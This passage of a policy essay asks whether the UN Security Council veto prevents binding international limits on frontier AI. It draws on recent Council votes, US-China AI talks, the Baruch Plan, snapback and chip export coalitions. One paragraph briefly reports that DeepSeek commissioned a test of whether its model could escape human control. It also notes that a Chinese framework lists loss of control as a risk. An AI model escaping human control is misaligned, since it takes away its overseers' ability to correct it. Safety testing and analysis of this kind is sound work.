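The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Only 61.4 per cent had the support of all fifteen members, compared with 83.9 per cent between 2014 and 2023. Members cast eight vetoes in 2024, on seven drafts, the highest figures since 1986. In 2025 they cast four, which the United Nations describes as the lowest level since 2021, but this may only mean that governments brought fewer drafts they expected to be vetoed to a vote.

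The United States cast two of the four vetoes in 2025. Both blocked drafts on the war in Gaza that the ten elected members had written jointly, and each draft won fourteen votes. Elected members can therefore draft a resolution together and supply more than enough votes for it, but a single permanent member can still block it.

Russia and China have also let important texts pass that they disliked. On 30 September 2025 they abstained on Resolution 2793, which authorised a force to suppress gangs in Haiti and had the support of countries in the region. On 17 November they abstained on Resolution 2803, which endorsed an American peace plan for Gaza, authorised a stabilisation force there and had the support of the Palestinian Authority and Arab governments. Vetoing either would have offended the states closest to the problem. The sponsors of an AI resolution could look for similar backing among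 states that have no leading AI companies and fear being harmed by other countries' systems. But the Haiti and Gaza resolutions mainly authorised willing governments to act and did not require Russia or China to change anything at home, which a limit on AI would do.

Agreement on a text also no longer guarantees that anybody will check whether states obey it. When Russia and China ended the Iran panel in September 2026, the American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, complained that members had also delayed or refused the appointment of sanctions experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic, the Associated Press reported.

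The United States is not a reliable sponsor either. Under Trump, it has opposed the Council's work on climate change, and Security Council Report finds it closer to Russia and China than to Britain and France on some general subjects.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American government changed. In July 2026, the Biden-Xi understanding was still the only concrete one on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

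Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026, setting up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, but otherwise the two texts nearly match. Both governments promised to "exchange views" but not to limit anything.

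They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The only line on AI in China's official account was that the two countries should prevent its security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned regulation could hamper innovation.

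Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the most specific result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no AI system should carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's one-line account does not include this. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called the agreement "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

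None of these understandings limits the size of training runs or provides a way to verify such a limit. They also do not cover third countries or the Security Council. A state that built a dangerous system would not break any rule agreed by the United States and China, so the Council would have no US-Chinese limit to extend to that state.

Chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. But the two presidents are still talking. They had met three times in 2026 by then and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

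Thorbecke sees more promise inside China's AI industry. One analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on a new model with outside assessments of its risks, and DeepSeek has commissioned a test of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A Chinese government framework issued in September now lists loss of control as a risk. These steps make a shared view of the danger more likely, but none of them commits China to any limit on what it may build.

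### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed removing the veto for a single technology, atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Violators would face guaranteed punishment, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect itself or a friend. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

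Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the bombs. He refused any change to the veto. On 30 December the commission approved the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

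The veto was only one reason the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, did not want foreign inspectors, and had little reason to trust an American promise to disarm last. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought the punishment clause added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly lead the Soviets to reject it. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to confront it, whatever the UN's voting rules.

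A modern version could avoid amending the Charter if the United States and China promised in their own treaty not to veto action on a verified breach. Britain and France have made a similar promise by signing a 2015 code of conduct against voting down credible draft resolutions to stop mass atrocities. The United States, China and Russia have not signed it. A permanent member that broke its promise would violate the treaty, but its veto would still count.

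### Consent given in advance

Snapback, the procedure that restored the Iran sanctions in 2025, worked better than Baruch's plan because the permanent members gave up their veto over only one decision about one country. It would be harder to adapt to a holdout not yet identified. Sanctions on Iran already existed and the Council only had to suspend them, whereas for AI it would have to write them in advance. If a snapback clause covered any country, one permanent member could accuse a government of exceeding the limit and then veto the resolution that would stop the sanctions from taking effect. Elected members would be unwise to give the permanent five that power over their own countries.

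The drafters could reduce this danger by requiring a technical body to confirm the breach first, or by applying the clause only to states that had joined the AI agreement and then left. Those states would at least have known the terms when they joined. The permanent members could legally apply the clause to themselves too, but the United States would then have to let China or Russia start UN sanctions against it, and its present government is very unlikely to agree.

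Any permanent member can keep a duty with no end date in force by vetoing its repeal. David Caron, the lawyer whose ideas anticipated snapback, called this the "reverse veto". Iraq was the main example. The Council imposed sanctions in August 1990, and by the late 1990s Russia, China and France wanted to ease or end them. But the United States and Britain would not agree to lift them, and they stayed in force until after the invasion of 2003.

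An open-ended Council duty would protect an AI limit against a change of government. A new American president could withdraw from a treaty but could not repeal the duty if China objected. But the limit might turn out to be wrong. If researchers found a safe way to build more capable systems, one permanent member could still block a change, perhaps because it was behind and wanted to hold the others back. States that foresaw this would ask for an expiry date, which would let any permanent member end the limit by vetoing its renewal. A possible compromise is an open-ended duty whose numerical limits a technical body could raise or lower.

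### Acting without the Council

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where interest in AI has grown quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But countries agree less as texts become more specific. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. A second resolution, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing the general resolution, after supporting a similar version a year earlier.

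The Assembly can also recommend sanctions and other collective measures, including force, when a veto stops the Council from acting, under its 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*. In May 1951, during the Korean War, it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods to China and North Korea. Western governments largely followed it, while the Soviet Union and its allies voted neither for nor against it and ignored it. An Assembly vote could similarly make a chip embargo look less like the policy of a few rich countries. But the vote would not be binding, so a supplier that wanted the holdout's business could keep selling it chips.

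A coalition of the states that control AI chips would have more practical power than the Security Council, since it could immediately refuse to supply a holdout without asking the UN. But it could not compel other countries to stop smugglers.

The coalition's main difficulty would be China. The United States already uses export controls to slow Chinese AI, and Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The coalition therefore works best in the near future, before China can supply holdouts itself, and would last longer if China joined. China would probably ask for looser export controls in return, which would give it more of the computing power that an agreement is supposed to limit.

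### Whether the veto is fatal

The United States and China have most of the computing power for AI, and each can veto action against itself or its partners. The Council could therefore impose rules on every country except those most likely to build superintelligence. If both supported a resolution, other states could reasonably suspect them of using the UN to protect a duopoly.

This is true of the Council in December 2026. No binding limit on frontier AI could pass while the American government rejects global governance of AI in principle.

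But there can be no holdouts until there is an agreement. An agreement without both the United States and China would hardly be worth extending to other states, because it would not usefully limit AI. If both had joined, the main obstacle to a resolution would be gone, since the two governments would already have accepted the limits it would impose. They would also have a strong motive to act together, because each would be holding back its own companies and would not want a third country to benefit.

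The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a good precedent for rivals cooperating in this way. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. They had no Council order to enforce the treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. A US-Chinese agreement on AI could have a Council order from the start.

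The reply is convincing for a holdout that no permanent member wants to protect. It is weaker if Russia protects the holdout or demands too much in return for its vote, or if the holdout is a close American or Chinese ally. It also depends on a deal that Washington and Beijing, judging by their public statements, have not begun to negotiate. The veto is therefore a serious obstacle to creating a limit, but a smaller one to extending it to holdouts.

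### If one of the two breaks the deal

Suppose the United States and China accept a limit, the Council makes it binding on all states, and one of the two then secretly trains a larger system than the limit allows. The other could expose the breach and call a Council meeting, since no member can veto a procedural vote, but it could not obtain sanctions because the violator could veto them. The Council imposed no penalty when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, three years after voting for the resolution that endorsed it.

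If China broke the limit, the law would favour China. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a serious breach by one side of a two-party treaty lets the other suspend or end it, but no such rule frees a state from a Council decision. The United States would remain bound, and China could use the reverse veto, which was supposed to protect the limit, to block the resolution's repeal. In practice the United States would probably stop complying, and other governments would then see little reason to continue.

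The drafters could prepare for this by having the duty lapse, or by requiring a Council vote to continue it, if a technical body confirms a breach by a permanent member. Such a clause would remove the trap but also release every other holdout at the worst moment. Suspending the duty only for states that could compete with the violator might be better, though the states still bound would object to being the only ones restricted.

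Sanctions already in force against a third country would remain legally binding, but the state that had broken the deal might stop enforcing them, as Russia did with the sanctions on North Korea.

The United States and China would therefore have to deter each other outside the Council. Each would need to detect a forbidden training run early, through inspections or its own intelligence, and be able to respond before the other gained a decisive lead. It might respond by cutting off chips or equipment, or by resuming its own work. Resuming work would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so both governments have a reason to settle verification before they ask the Council to bind anyone else.
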